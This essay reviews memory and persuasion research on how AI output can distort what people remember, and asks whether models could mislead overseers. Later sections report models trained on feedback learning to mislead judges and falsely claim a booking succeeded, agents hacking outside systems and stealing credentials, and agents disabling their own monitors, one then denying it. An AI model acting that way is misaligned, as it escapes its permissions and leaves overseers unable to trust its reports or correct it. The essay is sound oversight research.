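Cryptomnesia matters more now that people think through problems with a chatbot. Zindulka and colleagues tested how well 184 people could tell their own contributions from an AI system's. Each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and listed five ideas for each, in a few words apiece. They worked alone on half the problems and used a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, on the other half. When they used the chatbot, the software made them copy its ideas instead of typing their own. They then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, using the chatbot for half of them.

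About six days later, the researchers showed participants their 40 sentences, mixed with 20 they had never seen. Fewer than 10% of participants had guessed that this second session would test their memory. For each sentence they remembered working on, participants said whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, and answered the same question about the wording. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how often these answers were right.

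| How they had worked | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report the differences as changes in odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds of correctly remembering the source of the sentence were about 10.8 to 1 when people had worked alone and 3.8 to 1 when AI had supplied only the idea, a fall of 65%. They fell by 63% when AI had supplied only the sentence. These percentages are larger than the drop of about 12 percentage points in the table because they measure the same result in odds. Memory for the source of the idea suffered more, with the odds falling by 95% when AI had supplied only the idea and by 86% when it had supplied only the sentence.

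When people had written their own sentence about the chatbot's idea, they correctly identified its source only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most of the time, they thought the idea was their own.

This result partly reflects the design of the test, because participants saw only the sentence, not the original idea. Those who recognised the writing style as their own or the chatbot's could easily assume that the idea came from the same source. That assumption would be right when one source supplied both the idea and the sentence, and wrong when the sources differed, which is the pattern in the table. More than half of participants (58%) said that style had sometimes helped them decide.

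Zindulka and colleagues reply that people were right about the sentences 80 to 90% of the time, whereas in other studies people trying to spot AI-written text do little better than chance. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because people know their own style far better than a stranger's. The researchers also used a model that separates remembering from guessing. They estimated that, when people recognised an item, they remembered who had supplied the idea only 39% of the time, compared with 62% for the sentence. When people had to guess who had supplied an idea, they tended to credit themselves.

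Participants overestimated the accuracy of their memory by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. When they had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, their confidence about where the idea came from was no useful guide to whether they were right. It averaged 80 out of 100, only five points lower than when they had done everything themselves.

The experiment didn't compare chatbots with human partners, so it can't show that chatbots confuse people more. People also mistake one another's ideas for their own after brainstorming together. Nor did the experiment measure whether people believed in an idea more because they thought it was theirs. But mistaking an AI's idea for one's own could weaken oversight. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system which failures to test for, picks one of its suggestions and writes the test plan. A week later, the engineer may remember choosing the test unaided,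 and so never ask whether the system steered them away from a more revealing one.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

AI suggestions can also change what people think about the subject they are writing on. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Its suggestions favoured social media for some participants and criticised it for others.

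The assistant roughly doubled how often people argued for its side. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without its help and took only 11.5% from it entirely, so they weren't simply accepting whatever it offered. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Overall, the favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

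Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced. About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought it had affected their argument. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told AIhub (*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023) that writing this way feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid".

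Sterling Williams-Ceci led two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total, published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's position. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), reports that most participants were unaware of the bias. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, telling participants about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

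These results may reflect ordinary persuasion, if participants found some of the assistant's suggestions convincing. Cryptomnesia is another possible explanation, as people might mistake the assistant's arguments for their own and trust them more as a result. But Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people within minutes of the writing task and didn't ask them who had supplied which argument.

They may also have persuaded themselves. Psychologists have long known that people who write in support of a position tend to move towards it, even if they remember why they wrote it. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the researchers behind the later experiments favour this explanation, and that the suggestions changed opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did. Information alone therefore probably didn't produce the shift, but it could still have come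 from either self-persuasion or a mistake about the source.

One result in the 2023 study does hint at a change in memory. At the end, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought about social media before the task. The researchers had assigned people to groups at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same. But the opinions they reported differed by 14% of a standard deviation, in line with the assistant they had used. Some people may have misremembered their earlier view as closer to their new one, though others may have wanted to sound consistent.

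Zindulka's team measured memory for sources but not opinions, and the writing studies did the reverse. A combined experiment could ask people a month later what they think and who supplied each argument. It could then check whether opinions shifted most among people who claim the assistant's arguments as their own. Such a link would still leave some doubt about the cause, because people may be readier to claim arguments they already agree with. A stronger test would remind a random half of the participants which arguments came from the assistant and see whether their opinions moved back.

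### What this means for labels on AI content

When a text is labelled as AI-written, people can see where it came from as they read. The label protects them a month later only if they remember it, connect it with the right claim and think of it when the claim comes to mind. Hovland and Weiss's participants could still name the sources when asked, but the trustworthy sources lost their early advantage over the untrustworthy ones. Zindulka's participants hardly needed a label, since they had operated the chatbot and copied its ideas themselves, yet within a week they credited themselves with many of those ideas. In the accident experiment, labelling a summary as AI-written made no clear difference even in the same session.

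While someone is reading, a label may still prompt them to check a claim before relying on it. A label that stays attached to the text also helps anyone who goes back to look, but a person who is sure an idea was their own has no reason to go back.

Asking people for the source at the moment of decision worked well in Jacoby's experiment. It may work less well with AI, because participants often answered wrongly even when Zindulka and colleagues asked them directly who had supplied each idea. A reviewer's memory is therefore a poor substitute for a record. Zindulka and colleagues recommend revision histories that show which ideas and which passages came from an AI system. If the reviewer is overseeing that same system, the system must not be able to edit the history. Otherwise, checking it would only expose the reviewer to another restatement of the claim.

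## Whether warnings and corrections undo the effects

Suppose a company discovers in September that an AI system has been putting false details into its weekly recaps since June. The company can delete the recaps and tell its reviewers what happened. But the reviewers have already read the recaps and may not remember which details came from them. Whether the company can repair the damage depends on how well people can stop relying on information they know to be false.

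### Continued influence

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said someone had carelessly left volatile materials in a closet. A later message corrected this and said the closet had been empty. Participants remembered the correction, but when the researchers asked why the fire was so intense, or why an insurer might refuse to pay, people still mentioned the volatile materials.

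A false claim can keep influencing people's reasoning after someone corrects it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In experiments on this effect, a correction usually reduces references to the false claim by at most half. Readers have no reason to believe the claim after the correction, so any remaining influence comes through memory.

One of the two main explanations is that people fail to update their causal story. The materials in the closet explained the fire, and the correction removed that explanation without supplying another. People may prefer a wrong explanation to none. Johnson and Seifert supported this account by showing that readers referred to the closet less often when they were given evidence of arson as an alternative cause.

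The other explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction. Both the claim and the correction stay in memory, but a question about the fire brings the claim to mind automatically, while remembering that it was false takes effort.

The two explanations suggest different repairs. If people need a complete story, the company should tell its reviewers what really happened in those weeks, not only which sentences were false. If people fail to retrieve the correction, the company should remind its reviewers of it whenever the subject comes up. Both processes may well be at work, so the company may need to do both.

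On average, a false claim has only a small effect after it has been corrected. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of about 0.1 standard deviations (a correlation of 0.05 in size). With an effect of that size, if we randomly chose one person who had read a false claim and its correction and another who had never read the claim, the first would rely on it more about 53% of the time. If the correction had worked completely, the figure would be 50%.

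Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well if the false claim came from a credible source, if people encountered it several times before the correction, or if the correction came late. All three conditions would apply to the reviewers who read false recaps from a trusted tool all summer. Corrections also work better when they come from the source of the misinformation, but people can't rely on a deceptive AI system to correct itself.

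Laboratory studies may also make correction look easier than it is. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.48 between correction and reduced belief when researchers had invented the misinformation, but only 0.14 when it was already circulating. False recaps about a reviewer's own project probably fall between the two, because the reviewer cares about the subject but hasn't heard the claims from anyone else.

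Researchers also disagree about how to measure a correction's success. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend their meta-analysis, in which they reported that attempts to debunk science misinformation were, on average, not successful. Their measure combined how much a correction reduced belief in a false claim with how much of the claim's effect remained. Suppose average belief in a false claim is 3 out of 10 among people who never saw it, 7 among people who saw it, and 5 among people who saw both the claim and a correction. The correction removed two points and left two, so the combined score is zero even though the correction helped.

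Butler and colleagues objected that readers would take such a score to mean that corrections do nothing. Chan and Albarracín reply that they never claimed this, and they put the effect of correction alone at 0.39 standard deviations. That effect makes it worthwhile for the company to tell the reviewers. Whether the company can then trust their judgement as if they had never read the recaps depends on how much of the belief remains, which the disputed score measures.

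### Warnings about details nobody has identified

A correction names the false claim, but an investigator often knows only that an account contained errors, and so has to warn people about the account as a whole. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) pooled 25 papers in which researchers gave such a warning after the misinformation and immediately before the memory test. The table shows the average share of correct answers in the eight papers that allow the fullest comparison.

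| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| People given false details | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Control group | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Gap | 23.2 points | 8.1 points |

Warnings removed almost two-thirds of the misinformation effect. This is good evidence that many of the original memories survive, because a warning contains no information about the event and can only help people use what they already remember.

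Blank and Launay found that warning people that an account definitely contained errors was not significantly more effective than warning them that it might. Attacking the source's honesty or competence didn't make warnings more effective either. These comparisons rest on few studies, so they could have missed real differences.

The exception was enlightenment, in which researchers explained why they had planted false details and how the experiment worked. No significant misinformation effect remained afterwards. Only three papers used this method, and its advantage was uncertain in a more cautious analysis. But the result makes sense, because someone who knows how the deception worked can search their memory for two conflicting versions instead of accepting the first one that comes to mind. Sensitization instructions are a related approach. *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation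 effect* (2024) reports a smaller effect and less overconfidence among people who received them. The company should therefore explain how the system misled people, as well as announcing that it did.

Warnings can work even better when they come first. In *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, 21 people received a warning before they encountered false details and 22 received none. The warned group correctly answered 59% of the questions about those details, and the unwarned group answered 37% correctly. On questions about details the account had left vague, the groups scored 64% and 63%, so the early warning removed most of the effect. But the groups were small, and nobody can give a specific early warning about a deception they haven't discovered. Early warnings also do less against continued influence. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued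 influence of misinformation* (2010), people relied on retracted information even when they had received a detailed explanation of the effect at the outset.

### Late warnings and repeated events

Most of the experiments that Blank and Launay pooled tested people within an hour of the misinformation. In *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*, Wulff, Karanian and colleagues tested warnings given a day later. Participants watched a silent 22-minute burglary scene from the film *Rififi*. The next day, some took a memory test and the others played a game. Everyone then listened to an account of the burglary with false details.

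People who had taken the test were more easily misled, probably because the questions drew their attention to the same details in the account. A warning shortly after the account raised this group's accuracy on the misleading items from 23% to 36%. In a second experiment, where the warning came 24 hours after the account, accuracy was 32% without it and 37% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

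Wulff and colleagues conclude that warnings work best soon after the misinformation. The evidence that warnings stop working entirely after a day is weaker. In the second experiment, the tested group gave the false detail on 51% of misleading items without a warning and 37% with one, although the overall analysis found no significant effect. Blank and Launay also found no reliable link between the delay and how much of the misinformation effect remained, but only a few of their studies had delays of a week or more, including one of five weeks. A warning might still help after three months, but nobody has shown that it does.

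Reviewers face another difficulty because many of the events they remember resemble each other. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, showed 309 people four videos of similar surveillance missions. Participants then watched another supposed agent describe the first mission. Some false details in that description were new, and others came from one of the other three missions. Before the memory tests, half the participants read a warning that people's reports can contain mistakes.

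The warning had no significant effect when people had to recall the details themselves. When they chose from a list, it reduced their acceptance of new false details from about 25% to 16%, but their acceptance of details borrowed from another mission only went from 17% to 16%. This difference would be expected if people reject a false detail by noticing that they never saw it, because they had seen the borrowed details in a different video. The warning didn't significantly increase the number of correct answers on any test, so people who rejected a false detail did not reliably recover the true one.

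A reviewer who has looked at dozens of similar test runs is in a similar position. If a recap attributes a result from one run to another, the result will feel familiar because the reviewer did see it, and a general warning may not help. The experiment used a mild warning and only two details of each type per person, so a fuller explanation might work better.

### What warnings cost

Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. Gerald Echterhoff and colleagues found that, after a warning, people rejected some correct details because the discredited account had also mentioned them. They called this the tainted truth effect.

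On average, warnings seem to do little harm to accurate memory. In the table above, warnings lowered the control group's accuracy by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Smołka and Rubínová found no such drop in their main analysis, though they found some sign of one in a second analysis when people chose from a list. In Wulff and colleagues' first experiment, the tested group's accuracy on details that the account had repeated correctly was 79% without a warning and 68% with one. Some of that drop may not be lost memory, because people without a warning could repeat what they had just heard.

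Even a small drop in accuracy on true details could matter if most of an account is true. Suppose a recap contains 100 details, two of them false. If warnings raise accuracy by 11.8 points on false details and lower it by 3.3 points on the rest, a reviewer gains about 0.2 correct answers and loses about 3.2. At those rates, a warning improves overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the details are false.

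This calculation assumes that an uncertain estimate of the harm is accurate and that every detail matters equally. A deceiver would choose the two false details because they matter, so correcting them could justify some doubt about the other 98. Still, the calculation is a good reason to identify the false details where possible, rather than tell reviewers to distrust a whole summer of recaps.

### Discrediting AI or debunking its claims

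*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,223 Americans, that tested whether reminding readers beforehand that AI systems make mistakes is enough to protect them from misleading text. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone, and then edited it. Some participants saw ChatGPT named as the author and others saw a human name, while a control group read a text without the misleading arguments. After a one-minute puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements on the subject.

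The article influenced people about equally under either name. In the first experiment, some participants first read a passage explaining how AI systems can be biased and invent facts. Others saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes after they read the article. Neither warning reduced the article's influence. The passage made people trust AI less in general, but they didn't apply that distrust to the article. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers knew too little economics to find the flaws.

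The second experiment used a new article, with invented experts and statistics, and added a 77-word debunking. The debunking said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the criticisms of trickle-down economics. The table shows how far each group's agreement remained above the control group's, in standard deviations calculated from the paper's test statistics.

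| Group | Remaining influence |
|---|---|
| AI article only | 0.85 |
| AI discredited beforehand | 0.60 |
| Article debunked afterwards | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.20 |

Debunking significantly reduced the article's influence, while discrediting AI alone did not, but the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. Combining them reduced the influence more than either did alone. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the influence, which is too strong. The remaining influence of 0.20 was not statistically significant, but in their Bayesian analysis the data were only about twice as likely if no influence remained as if some did.

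The conditions also favoured the correction, which came straight after the article and only a minute or so before the questions. The experiment therefore can't show how long the benefit lasts. The questions measured agreement with an economic policy rather than memory, so some of the effect that remained after the correction may be ordinary persuasion. The experiment supports telling people what was wrong with a specific AI-written text over telling them that AI is unreliable.

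### A false memory may not change a verdict

People don't necessarily act on a false memory, even when it survives a warning or correction. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (Xie, 2026) reanalysed an experiment with 275 mock jurors. They read a transcript of a sexual assault trial, rated the defendant's guilt and the complainant's credibility, and then discussed the case by text with two computer-controlled jurors, who introduced four false details. The details favoured the prosecution in one group and the defence in another, while in a third group the two computer-controlled jurors contradicted each other. For example, the transcript said the complainant and defendant had known each other for four weeks, but the computer-controlled jurors might claim two weeks or six.

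After the discussion, participants rated guilt and credibility again and then took memory tests. Those who had heard the pro-prosecution details wrongly attributed 27% of the false details to the trial, while those who had heard the pro-defence details wrongly attributed 13%. Yet the two groups' judgements of the case shifted by almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.29).

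That interval rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The jurors had also committed to a verdict before the discussion, which may have made them reluctant to change it, and they may not have thought the length of an acquaintance was important to the question of guilt. Xie also reanalysed two sentencing experiments with 1,647 people in which the facts clearly mattered. Mitigating circumstances, such as years of domestic violence, changed sentences by 1.8 and 2.4 points on an eight-point scale. Whether a judge or an AI system had recommended prison made no significant difference.

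A person can therefore have a false memory without having a false belief about the question that matters, so counting false memories can overstate the harm. It can also understate the harm, because about half of the participants in the Irish shopping mall study came to believe in an event they did not remember, and a memory test alone would have missed them. The juror result is only mildly reassuring, because a deliberate deceiver would not waste effort on details that don't affect the decision.

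### AI as the corrector

AI systems can also correct false beliefs. In an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the change lasted. The chatbot used evidence to answer each person's own reasons for believing, and a follow-up study found that the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without evidence. The chatbot therefore seems to have persuaded people by argument rather than by influencing their memory.

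*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such conversations also teach people to spot misinformation themselves. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and judged new items alone.

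The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average while people were using it. But their accuracy on new items after the conversation was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than at the start, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy before talking to the chatbot in each session fell by 6.8 points, which was not significant.

Rani and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of growing dependence on AI. However, the study had no group that did the same sessions without a chatbot, so boredom or tiredness could also explain the decline. In addition, 38 of the original 105 participants dropped out or failed attention checks. The results are better evidence that people learned nothing lasting than that the chatbot made them worse.

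How readily people followed the chatbot may matter more for oversight. When their first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations. The researchers had removed beforehand the items that the chatbot misjudged, so following it was nearly always the right choice. They didn't test whether people would follow a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer. Until someone tests this, it would be risky to let an AI system correct the record of its own deception, or to assume that reviewers would notice if a second system got the correction wrong.

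### How much late detection can repair

A correction should remove most of the damage if the company finds the deception within hours, knows which details were false and can show reviewers what really happened. After three months, with dozens of similar events and no list of the false details, a correction should remove much less of the damage, but no experiments show how much.

A correction also changes only what reviewers think from then on, so a release they approved in July still stands. The company would have to remake the decisions that depended on the recaps, using the original records and preferably reviewers who never read the false versions. This avoids having to repair anyone's memory, but it is possible only if the records exist and the AI system could not alter them.

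The public can't be replaced the way misled reviewers can. Many people who read a false claim will never see the correction, and an election held before the correction will usually stand. Late detection can still stop false claims from spreading further, and corrections can reduce belief among the people they reach, but neither can change the choices people made while they believed the claims.

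## Whether a model could mislead overseers or the public in this way

Since corrections repair only part of the damage, much depends on how likely an AI system is to cause it. Researchers have changed people's memories with AI output, but they chose the falsehoods and made sure people saw them. For an AI system to shape beliefs this way in ordinary life, five things would have to be true:

1. People encounter the system's account of the past often enough for it to affect them.
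2. The laboratory effects also occur in these people.
3. People rely on their memory even where a record exists or could exist.
4. The system comes to give misleading accounts, because the model plans to, because training rewards it or because an operator instructs it to.
5. Nobody notices.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%. In practice they are connected, since a reviewer who is too busy to open the records is more likely both to rely on memory and to miss a false account. The likelihood of the premises also differs between overseers, whose job is to check the system, and the public, who mostly use it to find things out.

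### What overseers read and what they remember

Overseers can hardly avoid relying on AI accounts of what AI systems have done. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review tens of millions of interactions with its internal coding agents and flag actions that break company policy or depart from what the user wanted. One person spending a minute on each interaction would need more than 80 working years to read ten million of them. Staff therefore depend on what the monitor flags and on what the agents report about themselves.

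Many of an agent's reports describe work the overseer didn't see, such as work done overnight, so a false report can't distort their memory of it. The misinformation effect can occur only for things overseers experienced themselves, such as instructions they gave, changes they approved and test results they looked at. If an agent misstates these later, it could change what overseers remember. As agents do more work unattended, overseers will have fewer such memories to distort. Repetition and source amnesia will matter more, because both can affect beliefs about events a person never saw.

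### Whether expertise protects overseers

The laboratory effects might be smaller in overseers because they know their subject. The best recent evidence on this comes from research on persuasion rather than memory. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, in text conversations about British political issues. The AI systems changed opinions more than any group of humans did. Their lead was 7.0 percentage points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

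Knowledge therefore reduced AI's advantage but didn't remove it. However, the participants were members of the public. The figures also compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how much knowledge protects people from persuasion in general.

Expertise also does little to help people remember details such as whether a test passed on Tuesday or Thursday, because both are plausible. Yildirim argues in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (2026) that an AI system can distort an expert's judgement even when the system contradicts something the expert knows. This is possible, but it remains a guess because the experiments on AI and memory used volunteers rather than professional overseers.

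### Records that nobody opens

AI companies can log what their agents do, so in principle overseers don't have to rely on their own memory. But logs help only if someone reads them. A reviewer who receives 40 recaps a day and needs ten minutes to check each one against the log would spend almost seven hours a day checking.

People sometimes fail to check an AI system's output even when lives are at stake. Yildirim describes an internal US Department of Defense investigation into a military strike on an elementary school in Iran that killed more than 150 people. The investigators partly blamed overreliance on an AI system, which had recommended the school as a target because of outdated data. This was not a case of false memory, but it shows that having a human in charge does not guarantee a careful check.

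Logs are more useful once somebody suspects a problem. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but few weekly recaps will ever be examined that closely.

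The AI system must also be unable to change the logs. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had stolen company credentials and tampered with its cloud environment. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), the agents targeted automated systems that evaluated the models' performance. They did not affect the records those systems reviewed, but a company can't assume its records are safe just because it keeps them.

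Overseers are likely to rely on memory for routine approvals, but less likely to when a decision is important enough to prompt an investigation and the logs are intact.

### Whether training would teach a model to mislead

Companies often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that get high ratings. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, this training may reward the model for being convincing.

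*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with small models that answered questions about long stories or wrote computer programs. Paid judges had three minutes to assess each story answer and ten to assess each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted more of their mistakes. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people usually run.

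Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll point out that the original experiment cut the stories very short. In 86 to 88% of examples, the model being trained received too little of the story to work out the answer. The reward model, which stood in for human raters during training, received none of it.

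When Chandna and his colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model's scores no longer rose as its performance on the task fell. They retested only one version of the story task and did not repeat the human part of the study. They still think training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

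Their criticism may even make the original result more relevant to memory. The models learned to mislead a judge that could not see the story. A reviewer who rates a recap after forgetting the events is in much the same position, because they can judge only whether the recap sounds right.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model from Meta to win approval from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the system returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and behaved normally with nearly everyone else.

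The booking model misreported its own actions, which is one of the main things overseers need to detect. But the training did not reward it for changing anyone's memory. The simulated users were language models that could see the conversation, and each conversation lasted only one or two turns. Training like this can teach a model to lie about things users can't see, but it can't teach a model to exploit forgetting, because the simulated users don't forget.

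### Planning and instructions

A model could also mislead people deliberately. It would need a goal that a false memory would serve, some idea of what the overseer had forgotten, and a chance to bring the subject up again. Current agents can pursue forbidden projects for several days, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. METR describes how the agents coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board.

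Attacking computers differs from trying to change what people believe. OpenAI said in its August report on the attacks on its own network that it had found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". OpenAI did not respond when Insurance Journal asked whether this meant there had been some attempts.

An operator could instruct a model to mislead people, as researchers did in some of the experiments. A company that sells an AI system might do this to make customers or outside auditors remember the system's test results more favourably. It would have less reason to deceive its own safety staff, although one department might want to mislead another.

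### The agent that denied removing its monitor

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened systems meant to detect misbehaviour. The first, which used the model GPT-6.1 Sol, switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team on 3 October while repairing a testing system. It had an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search of the workplace chat app Slack and treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

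The second agent used GPT-6 Astra. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the agent removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not done so. OpenAI discovered this on 6 October.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. The agents may have been too persistent in following instructions, or they may have tended to evade monitoring.

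The agent's false denial would be influence through memory if, for example, the programmer had noticed that the monitor was gone, but the denial later led them to remember it as still in place. If the programmer believed the denial at the time, it worked as an ordinary lie.

The first agent misunderstood an earlier instruction, so the user's memory of that instruction could have mattered. If the agent had later reported that it suppressed the alerts as instructed, the user would have had to remember exactly what that passing instruction covered, and might have come to remember asking for the alerts to stop.

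There is no documented case of an AI system deliberately changing an overseer's memory to mislead them, or doing this to the public outside an experiment. This is only mildly reassuring, because monitors like OpenAI's check agents' actions and not the memories of staff.

### Whether overseers would notice

OpenAI caught the false denial, so overseers can detect at least some false statements about recorded actions. Detecting a plan may be harder. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The company called this serious, but said the model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. A plan to change someone's memory over several weeks would probably be complex enough to leave traces in that reasoning.

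A habit learned in training might leave fewer traces. When Williams and colleagues let their models reason in private, they found some signs of strategic manipulation, but more often the reasoning justified whatever behaviour the training had rewarded. The manipulative models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Removing problematic conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation.

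Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading answers from a model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

Overseers may find a selective recap harder to catch than a false denial. A log can show that a monitor was missing when the agent said it was in place. But if every sentence in a recap is true, a reviewer has to compare the recap with the whole log to find what was left out.

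### What the public learns from AI

The public often encounters AI accounts of the past. Hackenburg and colleagues report that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. People also see AI summaries when they search the web. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) searched Google for a 1919 strike in Seattle and found an AI summary at the top of the results. They also note that Wikipedia reported a substantial fall in traffic and blamed generative AI.

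Karell's team tested what people learn from such summaries. Participants read about the Seattle strike and about student protests in 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. They read Wikipedia's text, a standard GPT-4o summary, or a GPT-4o summary with a liberal or conservative slant. All versions were factually accurate. The AI summaries improved recall by 0.48 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen reader of an AI summary would outscore a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 63% of the time. Recall also improved when the summaries had a political slant or a label saying that AI had written them.

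The same team examined opinions in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026). The two papers appear to describe the same experiment, since both report 1,912 participants, the same events and the same four kinds of text. The table shows participants' average opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

| Text | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
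|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| Standard AI summary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| Liberal AI summary | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| Conservative AI summary | 3.36 | −0.13 |

People can therefore learn more facts from an AI summary and still adopt its slant. The liberal version influenced all groups, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on people who were already conservative. Karell and colleagues suggest that people may remember AI summaries better because the sentences are shorter and easier to read. If so, people might also remember the errors in a false summary better, but this experiment used only accurate summaries.

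Participants gave their opinions immediately after reading, so the shifts may be ordinary responses to how the text presented the events. Karell calls the shifts "modest" in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, but says they could compound if someone often asks chatbots for facts. The experiment can't test this, because each person read only two summaries in one session.

Other experiments suggest the same. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on four debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary shifted their attitudes, intentions and policy support towards its position. Yildirim describes a 2025 study in which deepfakes and AI-written texts created false memories of invented political scandals and made people less willing to vote. That is closer to the concern here, though people who say they are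 less willing to vote may still do so.

The public is less likely than overseers to check a record. *First Impressions* (2026) cites evidence that people who see AI summaries are less likely to click on the links below them. It also cites a study by Govers and colleagues in which summaries of social media discussions made polarised threads seem balanced. People who rely on such a summary may later remember a calmer argument than the one that took place. A chat history can show what an assistant said, but few people will check it before repeating the claim months later.

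### Operators, swarms and rival messages

A company that runs a popular assistant can change what the assistant tells all its users by editing its instructions. Shu and colleagues mention that xAI's chatbot Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims. People noticed because the posts were extreme, but a slight slant in accounts of past events would be easier to miss.

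A misaligned model is a less likely source of one false history for everyone. Training a model to please its users rewards it for telling them what they already believe. In one of Williams and colleagues' tasks, the model inferred users' political views from their questions and learned to strongly endorse those views, even extreme ones. This could strengthen existing false beliefs, but it would push people in different directions.

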